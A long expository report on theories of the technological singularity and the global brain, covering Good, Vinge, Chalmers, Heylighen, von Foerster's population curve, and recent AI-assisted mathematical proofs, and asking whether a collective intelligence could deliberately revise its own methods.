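# Can a society-scale collective intelligence improve its own thinking after a technological singularity?

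## What does it mean for a society to improve its own thinking?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, above all intelligence, advances so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Most people who write about it focus on whether someone will build a machine that outthinks humans, and what that machine would do next. Others treat a whole society, including its computers and archives, as one problem-solving system, or collective intelligence, and ask what accelerating technology might turn it into. Such a system would have settled ways of reaching conclusions, some of which would probably be bad. Whether it could identify and correct them is a separate question from how intelligent it was to begin with.

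### Three senses of "singularity"

Authors use the word in at least three ways, often without saying which.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained why the step repeats. He argued that a machine that beats humans at design can produce something more intelligent than anything humans could have produced. Since humans produced the machine, it can produce something more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor.

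The argument does not specify the size of each step or the time between steps, so the rise could become extremely slow. It also assumes that each machine actually does what it is able to do. Good added that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed only if it were "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge shifted attention to what an observer can foresee. *Omni* magazine printed an early version of his argument in 1983, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes its comparison of the coming transition with "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point at which "our models must be discarded". He reasoned by analogy with animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people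 can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such experiments at far higher speeds would be as remote from us as we are from animals, and that we have no experience from which to predict what they would do. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

Then there is the mathematical sense, a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a clear account of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation

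dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is whatever is growing, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly A feeds its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential: A doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. If r is greater than 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and the curve climbs towards a vertical line. Take r = 2 and suppose that the first doubling takes ten years. The next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and the entire infinite series is over in twenty years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The date marks a point before which the model must stop fitting the world.

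The best-known date of this kind, Friday, 13 November 2026, has just passed. It comes from a 1960 paper in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population and found that it ran to infinity on that day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026—they got it all wrong* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. World population is now a little over eight billion. Economists still use this kind of mathematics, now to model research done by machines. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation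 of software research, with 5% automation elsewhere in the economy, produced a singularity within six years.

One of these senses can apply without the others. Von Foerster's curve involved no superhuman mind, and an intelligence explosion could level off far above the human range without approaching infinity. Chalmers treats Good's sense as the core one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), instead set Good's and Vinge's ideas beside a third school, "accelerating change". Its members expect technology to follow smooth, typically exponential curves and think they can extrapolate them, whereas Vinge thinks extrapolation fails.

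### Supposing that it happens

This report supposes that technology has outrun the old trends, and considers what a society could then do about its own reasoning. Vinge, whose sense of "singularity" is the strongest, still reasoned at some length about how later minds might communicate and merge. If he had applied that sense strictly, he would have had to discard every existing model, including any model of how societies correct themselves, and there would be nothing left to study. On his looser reading, some general points about error and correction may hold even where detailed forecasts fail.

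Several authors and heads of AI companies think the process is already under way. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) presents it as the continuation of a rise in complexity that began with biological evolution. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that both population and economic output fitted a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. But population growth had peaked in 1970, and they took this early slowdown as a sign that the world had already entered the transition to a new regime. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that June that it was past the event horizon. In July 2026, Altman said that "we are now in the singularity".

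Announcements that the singularity has begun are hard to confirm, partly because the speakers rarely say which sense of the word they mean. Good's sense, in which machines design better machines, can at least be partly measured. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's figures, that by mid-August 2026 the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. Li and colleagues still conclude that such figures do not establish a runaway loop, because they don't measure how much each round of research improves the next. If the transition has begun, though, today's institutions and AI systems are early cases of a post-singularity collective intelligence, and evidence about them counts for more than an analogy would.

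### Vinge's four routes

Good's explosion starts with one machine, although Good expected that until it existed the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in a close, "symbiotic" relationship. Vinge saw four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
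- The interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users themselves would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The network route matters most for a society. Vinge's wording makes the users part of the entity that wakes up, rather than its owners or customers. Vinge also thought this route might come first. Of the projects the 1993 essay recommends, the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest, and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The essay's evidence for this was modest. The people who kept computers running already relied on the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and Vinge guessed that without it the machines would break down under their own complexity.

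On a smaller scale, Vinge proposed networked teams that would work as a "combination organism", with shared databases and something like a "Rules of Order" to keep the group focused and separate members' expertise from their egos. He warned that in a political setting, this kind of automation would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

The argument doesn't require a society to be conscious, although talk of waking up suggests it. For the explosion argument, Chalmers defines intelligence by how a system behaves, and the same definition works for a network, which can be judged by the problems it can solve. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in Vinge's direction. They argue that intelligence is social and plural by nature, so progress in AI will depend on building institutions that people and machines share.

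### What makes an intelligence collective, and society-scale

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, with its tools and rules, to solve problems that its members could not solve as well alone. Michael Nielsen, in *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*, credits the French theorist Pierre Lévy with first developing the term in earnest, in the mid-1990s. Lévy's premise was that "no one knows everything, everyone knows something", and that the task is to use those scattered skills. Lévy also made constant enhancement part of the definition. That requirement is better left out here, because a group can be very good at solving problems without getting better at it.

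A scientific community shows the parts of a society-scale collective intelligence. It has members who know different things, tools such as telescopes and software, and shared records that let a chemist build on the work of someone who died a century ago. It also has rules for settling questions, such as what counts as a proof, who reviews a paper, and when a failed replication is enough to reject a claim. A committee needs very little of this, because its members can remember what they agreed and argue in person. Most members of a society will never meet, so they need records to learn from one another and, when they disagree, a procedure that both sides accept. A million people at a parade aren't a society-scale intelligence despite their number, because as a crowd they have no way of finding out that they are wrong about something.

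The largest version of the idea is the global brain. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen adopted the term from earlier writers to describe the worldwide network of people and machines as one such system.

### Capacity, selection and deliberate revision

Suppose that the scientific community is doing better than it did twenty years ago. That could be true in very different ways.

A society may simply gain more capacity to think, through more scientists, faster machines or more hours of work. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 6 October 2026, which Li and colleagues describe as falling into 372 families of related results. This gives mathematicians an enormous amount of new material, but it could happen without any change in how anyone decides whether a proof is right.

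A society can gain capacity without thinking better. Chalmers assumes that added speed alone does not count as added intelligence. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of canine life. Ord argues that many recent economic models of self-improving AI track how efficiently a system computes, and so describe an explosion in the supply of labour. This gives a lower bound on what might happen, but the models leave out the growth of intelligence itself. Capacity still helps, because a community with spare labour can check results that it used to take on trust.

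Methods can also improve through selection that nobody intended. For example, a few laboratories might keep unusually careful notebooks. If their results hold up and they attract more students, those students may take the habit to laboratories of their own, and after a generation careful notebooks could be normal. Vinge describes natural selection in this way, with the world acting as its own simulator, so every variant has to be tried in the real world before the worse ones drop out. This process is slow, and it favours habits that help a laboratory spread, which may not be the habits that make its results true. A habit of exaggerating weak findings could spread the same way.

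In deliberate revision, by contrast, the community finds a fault in how it reaches conclusions and changes its method because of that fault. The question of a society improving its own thinking is about this kind of change.

The OpenAI manuscripts also show how easily correcting a society's results can be mistaken for improving its thinking. A day after the release, someone found a sign error, and three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn. This corrected the record, but the community could have done it without changing how it checks results. To revise that method, people would have had to find the feature of the checking that let the error through and change it for future work. For example, they might have refused to release any manuscript without a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Many of the 722 came with such proofs, but not all.

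To revise its method deliberately, a group needs someone who can describe the current one, which is hard when the method is a tangle of habits. It also needs evidence that ties particular failures to the method and not to bad luck or careless individuals, and a way to get its members to work differently afterwards. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a related point when he distinguishes a group that merely holds consistent beliefs from one that reasons about them.

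A society doesn't improve its own thinking just because its members act deliberately. On Cohen's account, von Foerster's curve failed because people chose to have fewer children, but each couple was deciding about its own family and not about the world's population. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls that von Foerster wanted humanity to do something about population growth rather than wait for the planet's limits to do it. Growth did slow, but much of the slowing came from separate household decisions that nobody had planned for the species as a whole. Similarly, thousands of scientists may each improve their own practice without the community ever examining the practice they share.

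Some cases combine selection with deliberate revision. A funding agency might try two ways of reviewing grant proposals side by side, compare the research that results, and keep whichever did better. The agency selects a method by its results, but this still counts as deliberate revision because people set up the trial, chose the standard for judging it, and can change that standard if it rewards the wrong thing. This may be the most common form of deliberate revision in a large society, since few people could predict which review method will work best, and a trial doesn't require them to.

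## Why might accelerating change turn a society into a collective intelligence?

Vinge thought that a computer network and its users might "wake up" together, but he described no process that would cause this. Heylighen, who has worked on the question since the mid-1990s, proposed one. He argues that technology makes everything cheaper and faster, which causes new kinds of problems. Societies develop institutions to contain them, and he expects those institutions to eventually join the world's people and machines into a single thinking system, the global brain.

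### An old idea without a mechanism

People have compared society to a living body since at least Aristotle, as Heylighen recounts in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out the comparison in detail but did not extend it to a brain. He noted that consciousness in a society is spread through all its members, whereas an animal has one organ for thinking.

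In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and anyone could consult it. Wells hoped this would give humanity a common purpose and lead to world peace. However, the world brain would only store knowledge, and people would still do all the thinking.

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution produces ever more complex and more conscious beings. He thought it was now joining human thought and communication into a layer around the planet, the "noosphere", where minds would finally unite. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, updated Teilhard's idea in 1982 and coined the phrase "global brain". Russell thought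 that meditation might help people reach this unity.

Heylighen complains that these authors never explain how or why a new level of organisation would arise. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that a brain has about ten billion neurons and that the Earth would soon have almost as many people. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy. Ten billion people would not think as a whole without the right connections, and neither would ten billion neurons.

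### More from less

Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* starts with competition. Whether two rivals make cars or seek religious converts, the one that achieves more with the same effort and materials has an advantage. The other must copy it or drop out, and sooner or later someone finds an even more productive method. Following the designer Buckminster Fuller, Heylighen calls this tendency to do more with less "ephemeralization". It reinforces itself, because cheaper tools and spare time make the next invention easier.

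The evidence for this first step is good. By Heylighen's figures, the real price of food fell by 75% in half a century. Magellan's ships needed more than two years to sail around the world, while a plane in 1945 needed two weeks. Heylighen also calculates that the speed of transmitting information rose about a hundred billion times in 200 years, from a letter on horseback (0.03 bits per second) to an optical fibre (billions of bits per second). That figure is inflated because he assumes the courier carries a single letter, and a bag of a thousand would divide it by a thousand. But the delay also fell from a month to a fraction of a second, which matters more for the rest of his argument.

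More efficient methods reduce friction, Heylighen's term for anything that weakens an effect as it passes from one step to the next, such as the forgetting and garbling that degrade gossip. If each retelling keeps half of the details, about a thousandth of the story is left after ten retellings. If each keeps 99%, about 90% survives, and a forwarded email loses nothing. Goods, money and diseases also travel along such chains. With less friction, an event affects people sooner and further away, and people who would never have met start to interfere with one another.

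### How low friction destabilises a society

*Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (Heylighen, 2002) compares such a society to ice. A skater goes faster and further than a runner, but a skater who slips has very little to stop the fall. Harmful things spread through the society as easily as useful ones. In Belgium, for example, motor oil containing dioxin probably got into vegetable oil that manufacturers recycled as animal feed. By the time anyone discovered this, people all over the country had bought contaminated chickens and eggs.

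The danger is greater when each step amplifies the effect. Heylighen imagines a computer virus that doubles the number of machines it infects every day. After ten days it has infected about a thousand, enough for experts to notice and diagnose it. After twenty days it has infected a million, and large parts of the network may be unable to react. Defenders therefore have ten days to respond, or only one day if the network is ten times as fast.

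Heylighen's real example is the stock market crash of 1987, which he blames more on computer trading than on the state of the economy. Programs sold shares whenever the price fell below a set level, their sales pushed the price down, and the lower price made them sell more. Human traders had always been able to panic this way, but they needed time to learn a price and place an order, and meanwhile some could decide that the shares were now cheap and buy. Investigators recommended building delays into the trading programs to restore some of that friction. This was a small case of a society trying to revise its own thinking, because people found a fault in how a market sets prices and proposed a correction.

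A runaway process of this sort is easy to understand, and someone who knows its causes can roughly predict what it will do. Prediction becomes much harder when every event has many effects and some of them act back on their causes. People then try to keep up by gathering more information, but they soon reach their limits, since human working memory holds only about seven items at once. Heylighen points out that people who skip material for lack of time cannot tell whether it was important, because they would have to read it to find out. In a 1996 survey that he cites, two-thirds of managers suffered from increased tension because of information overload, and a third from ill health.

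Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, argues that the instability caused by accelerating change requires society to strengthen its "nervous system", its capacity for processing information and keeping control. He concludes that individuals can no longer manage the consequences of progress, and that larger systems will have to do it for them. He insists that people must be essential parts of these systems, whereas others, such as Chalmers, expect superhuman intelligence in a machine.

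This step is weaker than it looks because a society may badly need better coordination and still fail to get it. Falling friction also shortens the time available, as the virus example shows, so the need could grow faster than anyone can meet it. Heylighen admits that the Internet grew too quickly to develop efficient institutions.

### Coordination through traces

Heylighen again uses trial and error to explain where the coordination would come from. Two cars that meet at a narrow crossing may block each other, but a simple priority rule lets both through. People who follow such rules waste less, so the rules tend to last and spread. Heylighen calls anything that coordinates people in this way a "mediator", and institutions are his main example.

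Some mediators work without any agreement. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, which makes the same way easier for the next one. Eventually paths connect the feeding grounds with the watering holes, although no animal planned them or knew about the others. This is stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment, which biologists first observed in social insects such as termites. Heylighen thinks it avoids a standard obstacle to cooperation, the temptation to cheat a partner, because an animal and a path have nothing to compete for: walking keeps the path open, and the open path makes walking easier.

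The web suits stigmergy well because it can store a trace indefinitely and show it to anyone. Heylighen describes two ways this works.

In quantitative stigmergy, the traces rank things that already exist. Someone who finds a useful web page links to it from their own page. Google's PageRank algorithm scores each page by the links that lead to it, directly or through other pages. Searchers then find the high-scoring pages first, and some of them link to those pages too. In this way, millions of people who have never met produce a ranking together.

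In qualitative stigmergy, the traces lead people to make something new. For example, one person writes a paragraph for Wikipedia, a second corrects a mistake in it, and a third finds wording that both can accept. The site stores every earlier version, so anyone can undo damage. Heylighen sees variation and selection here too, since clear and accurate passages tend to stay while poor ones disappear. He stresses that most contributors to an article have never communicated directly. But Wikipedia also has discussion pages, written policies and administrators, which may contribute as much to the quality of its articles as the traces do.

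Heylighen finds both processes in the brain. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active in close succession. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed making the web learn the same way. If a reader opens two pages within a short time, the link between them gains weight or a new link appears, and links that few people follow eventually vanish. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes this as easy to do on one server but hard across many, because their owners would first have to agree on a common standard.

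Heylighen compares the writing of Wikipedia to conscious thought. A person with a hard problem makes notes and reads them back, which lets specialised parts of the brain use one another's results even though they have few direct connections. Heylighen sees the web as a similar notepad for all of humanity.

He considers the mechanisms virtually identical. The match is fairly close for Hebb's rule, because use strengthens a connection in both cases. But a popular connection can still mislead people. People link to entertaining falsehoods, and a company that wants visitors can plant links. A web that learned by Hebb's rule would become very good at taking people where others had gone before, but it would give them no way to find out whether those others had been right to go there.

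### A new level of control

The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin introduced the term "metasystem transition" for the joining of many systems under a new level of control. The usual example is the change from single cells to multicellular organisms, in which cells came to divide largely in response to signals from other cells instead of whenever they could. Heylighen expects human society to go through a similar change and become a "superorganism" that includes humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems, with the global brain directing it. The Principia Cybernetica FAQ connects this to the singularity by likening Vinge's machine that creates a more intelligent machine to "a global brain becoming intelligent enough to improve its own thinking".

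Every step in Heylighen's argument before the metasystem transition has happened somewhere. Productivity has risen, messages travel faster, markets have run out of control, and strangers have written an encyclopaedia together. The transition itself is an extrapolation. Traffic rules coordinate driving and PageRank coordinates searching, but no higher level of control connects the two, and Heylighen does not show that one is forming.

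Heylighen's appeal to selection is also harder to apply at this scale. Natural selection could favour well-coordinated bodies because there were many of them and they reproduced. There is only one global society, and he acknowledges that societies rarely reproduce. He thinks human society is less like an ant nest than a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone. He could answer that selection works within society, where rules, firms and websites compete and the winners change the environment for everyone. That may explain why the parts get better at what they do, but it doesn't show that they will fit together, since a rule can also spread because it benefits the people who adopt it, even if it harms everyone else.

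The larger gap in Heylighen's argument is that it does not show how a global brain could improve the way it learns. He takes it as a strength that mediators can arise without intention or design, but a process that needs no foresight gives no reason to expect any in the result. A global brain formed in this way might learn constantly from its users' behaviour and still contain nobody who examined how it learned or could correct a fault in the method. The FAQ moves from learning of this kind to deliberate self-improvement without explaining how one would lead to the other.

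### The forecast of a singularity around 2040

Heylighen expects the transition soon because he sees a feedback between people and technology. Better tools for communication help people invent things, and some of their inventions are better tools for communication. To express this mathematically, he borrows a model of world population from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

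Here N is the number of people, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows until it reaches bT, the number of people that current technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there is more technology to build on and more people to have ideas.

Now suppose that population stays close to its limit, so that N is roughly bT. Then N grows in step with T, and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = cN². This is Ord's equation with r = 2. Its solution is a hyperbola,

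N = 1/(c(t₀ − t))

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. If t₀ is 2040, the doublings come at these dates:

| Year | Years left until 2040 | Size (1840 = 1) | Time taken by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 200 | 1 | |
| 1940 | 100 | 2 | 100 years |
| 1990 | 50 | 4 | 50 years |
| 2015 | 25 | 8 | 25 years |
| 2027.5 | 12.5 | 16 | 12.5 years |

The quantity takes 175 years to grow eightfold, then grows eightfold again in the next 22. Most of the increase comes at the end, so someone looking at the data in 1990 would have seen nothing alarming.

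Heylighen's date of about 2040, "give or take a decade or two", summarizes estimates by other people: Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, von Foerster's 2026, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045, and Johansen and Sornette's 2052, give or take ten years. He wrote that the number mattered much less than the transition. The estimates are not fully independent, because von Foerster and Johansen and Sornette all used world population.

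Von Foerster's date has now passed. He and his colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had reasoned much as Heylighen later did. In most species, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. But creatures that communicate can form coalitions, so the three supposed that a larger human population would cope better with nature and therefore grow faster. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of past population, as Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. When they did this, the population was doubling about every 30 years. On their curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

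Their formula gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population was a little over 8 billion, up from roughly 3 billion in 1960.

The forecast looked good for a long time. In 1987 *Science* published an article by the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But according to Shendruk, population growth had peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast came out, and birth rates had begun to fall. Gibbs reports that the curve lost its accuracy only around 1993, so the totals stayed near it for almost thirty years after the acceleration had stopped. The same could happen with a measure of innovation that has followed a hyperbola so far, which is a reason for caution about extending it to 2040.

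Heylighen reports that Korotayev's model explains over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962 but breaks down afterwards. He attributes this to parents having fewer children, and investing more in each of them, when life becomes safer. The feedback with technology could then continue, with better health and education replacing population growth. Each person would have more "human potential", and so more ability to innovate.

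Heylighen presents this only as conceivable and concedes that human potential is difficult to measure. The close fit was to population counts, and he offers no comparable data for human potential, so the fit is weak evidence for a forecast about innovation. That forecast would also need evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier.

### When a society acts on its own picture of itself

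Rocha concludes more generally from the 1960 forecast that past data are a poor guide to the future of a system that can adapt and regulate itself, and he believes von Foerster intended this lesson. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that a stable population would require a birth rate about half the 1960 rate. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly at that level, although no world authority set it.

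Societies are hard to predict partly because of what Veitas and Weinbaum (2016), in *Living Cognitive Society*, call reflexivity. The members of a society create it through their collective behaviour, and the society in turn influences how they behave. Anyone who describes a society also belongs to it, so the description can change the society. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure.

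Veitas and Weinbaum's main example is hierarchy. People like to find stable patterns in messy information, so they picture society as fixed levels and build governments and other institutions to match. These institutions impose the levels on a society that is much more fluid, in which the same person may speak several languages and belong to both a fishing club and a golf club. This works well enough when change is slow, but they argue that when change accelerates, attempts to hold the structure in place increase the tension and make the whole society more fragile. They offer this as a way of thinking about society and do not test it against data.

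The global brain is also a picture of society, and it has already influenced what people try to build. Heylighen writes that he first saw the web as a potential global brain because learning in the brain resembles trails that grow stronger with use. He and Bollen then designed rules to make the web learn more like a brain. If enough engineers followed these rules, the web would come to resemble the picture, whether or not the picture was accurate at first.

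A society needs this effect to improve its own thinking, because a good diagnosis of a bad habit is useless unless it can change what people do. But people can act on a mistaken diagnosis just as readily, and once they have built institutions around it, much of what they observe will seem to confirm it. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore put their hopes in the interaction of many worldviews, with none dominant. They leave how to govern a society this way to future research.

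## Would superhuman intelligence be one machine or a network of people and machines?

Heylighen's global brain and the self-improving machine that Good and Chalmers described are rival forecasts of where superhuman intelligence will appear. In a 2012 *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's singularity paper, Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence can emerge only across a network of people, computers and other technology. Chalmers replied that nothing in this argument would stop a machine from reaching superhuman intelligence.

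### Heylighen's case against the lone machine

Heylighen's paper *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* is named after a thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank, cut off from its body. He thought a computer redesigning its own software would be in much the same position. In his view, intelligence comes from constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and muscles, so a sealed machine would have no way to correct its expectations. A toddler stacking blocks, by contrast, corrects an expectation each time a tower falls.

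A system that improves itself also needs values, because it has to prefer some results to others. Heylighen denied that a designer could simply install these values. He thought they needed a rich environment to develop in, and that self-improvement would level off without them.

His remaining argument would apply even if machines did become much better. Everyone can use faster chips and better algorithms, so any advance that helps a single machine should help the whole network as much. The network also has billions of human minds that the machine lacks, so on this reasoning the machine would never overtake it.

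### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers listed Heylighen among seven "wholehearted" sceptics in the symposium and complained that four of them, including Heylighen, had not really engaged with his argument. The argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI above that level, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise fails.

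None of the premises of Chalmers's argument equates intelligence with information processing. Someone who thinks intelligence is understanding can substitute that word, and Chalmers believes the argument still works. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers could put the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Chalmers admits that this would take more resources, and in a rough estimate he allows an extra century for it. He likewise says that if values need a rich environment, the worry about them doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

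This works against the claim that a superhuman machine is impossible. But it also partly supports Heylighen's view, because a robot that grows up among other intelligent systems is no longer a brain in a vat, and he could call it a member of a network. The two sides still disagree about whether the machine needs its surroundings only to develop or continues to depend on them. If engineers can supply a culture once and copy it, the machine can carry on without us, but if it has to keep learning from living people, it remains part of a larger system.

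Chalmers's answer to Heylighen doesn't address the argument that the network gains as much as the machine, but that argument has problems. In a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, Heylighen counted people's technology as part of the global brain insofar as it helps to process information. Any superhuman machine that people used would therefore belong to the global brain, and a part can't outdo the whole. This definition protects Heylighen's conclusion, but leaves open whether the people or the machine would be doing the thinking.

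The network also probably wouldn't gain as much. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of computing and five of people reading the results. If the computing becomes ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days, which is less than twice as fast. A machine that could also read the results ten times faster would finish in one day. And the network gains nothing from an advance that a company keeps secret. Heylighen told the interviewer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle to a true global brain, partly because nobody can improve algorithms they can't see.

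Chalmers discussed collective growth in his reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that culture and economic development also raise intelligence. Chalmers accepted that they might, but saw little reason to expect a community's intelligence to rise within centuries by anywhere near the gap between a mouse and a human. Hanson's example of such a rise had taken 100,000 years. Chalmers's objection is reasonable for a network of people with ordinary tools, but weaker for one that includes rapidly improving machines.

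### Heylighen's premises in late 2026

Heylighen saw little progress in stand-alone AI when he wrote. That has since changed, most obviously in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people have ever written. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked it with two independently written proof checkers, and neither found an error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent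 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

That proof had a human partner, Alpöge, who guided the approach. A project in August 2026 came closer to a machine working alone. A team of Claude agents, AI programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

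These agents had no bodies, but Lean could correct them because it accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. So Heylighen may have been right that a mind needs something outside itself to correct it, but wrong that this has to involve senses and muscles. Mathematics is the most favourable case, though. An AI studying a drug's effect on the liver would need data from real livers.

Heylighen's point that such systems draw on human contributions has held up better. The Fermat proof follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s. It builds on Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics, and adapts 106 files from two earlier human projects. Rubinstein has catalogued the published results that the Riemann proof relies on.

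But people finished making these contributions before the agents started. A system that has absorbed this work may no longer need the people who did it. To establish that people remain part of the system, Heylighen would need to show that they contribute while the agents are working.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from its own logs, describes what one person contributed to an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function lie on a single line. Before anyone had proved it, Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result Anthropic announced in August 2026. The work took 54 hours, in one conversation between a person and an instance of Claude, the "coordinator", which launched about sixty other instances to do the mathematics.

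The person suggested the starting points for three of the early attempts, which all failed, but their persistence mattered more. At the start, the coordinator reviewed the ideas left over from a previous session and reported that none amounted to a partial proof. The person told it to work on the problem anyway. Twenty-one hours in, after almost every attempt had failed, the person asked for more ideas. One of these led to a proof for half of the zeros, and the person then asked for a proof for two-thirds.

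This fits Heylighen's argument about values, since the person wanted the result and kept the work going. But the person's contribution was modest, a handful of short messages that another program might have been able to send.

### A plural intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues defend the network view but do not share Heylighen's doubts about AI. They think the idea of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, mainly because of how intelligence has grown in the past. They argue that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of the thinking into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the system more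 intelligent than the scribe.

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to create a larger social unit that can think, because each of these leaps did. It would include eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and intelligence would grow "like a city". Shifting combinations of people and machines, which they call centaurs, would do much of the work. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could split into copies, have each work on a different part, and combine the results, and each copy could split again. Evans and colleagues therefore want people to put as much effort into institutions for agents, including ones that check AI systems, as into the agents themselves.

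The historical argument rests on very few cases, and the first doesn't fit well. It relies on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that the demands of social life drove the evolution of higher intelligence. If so, individual brains improved as well as the groups they belonged to. In the later cases, nobody knew how to enlarge a brain, so people could make a society more intelligent only by connecting more brains. Engineers can enlarge an AI model, so this history may be a poor guide to what happens next.

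Evans and colleagues also point out that AI models learn from the written record of human social life. This explains where the models' abilities came from but, like Heylighen's point about human contributions, it leaves open whether the models will continue to depend on people.

### Debate inside a single model

Their most direct evidence is an experiment that two of them, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, helped run on reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models do well because the chain of thought works like a conversation between people with different views.

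Researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of both. They then used another AI model to search the resulting text for signs of conversation. After adjusting for its longer answers, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary relative to ask a question and then answer it, and about 21 points more likely to switch to a different viewpoint. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own steps, while the ordinary model raised no objections and reached a wrong answer.

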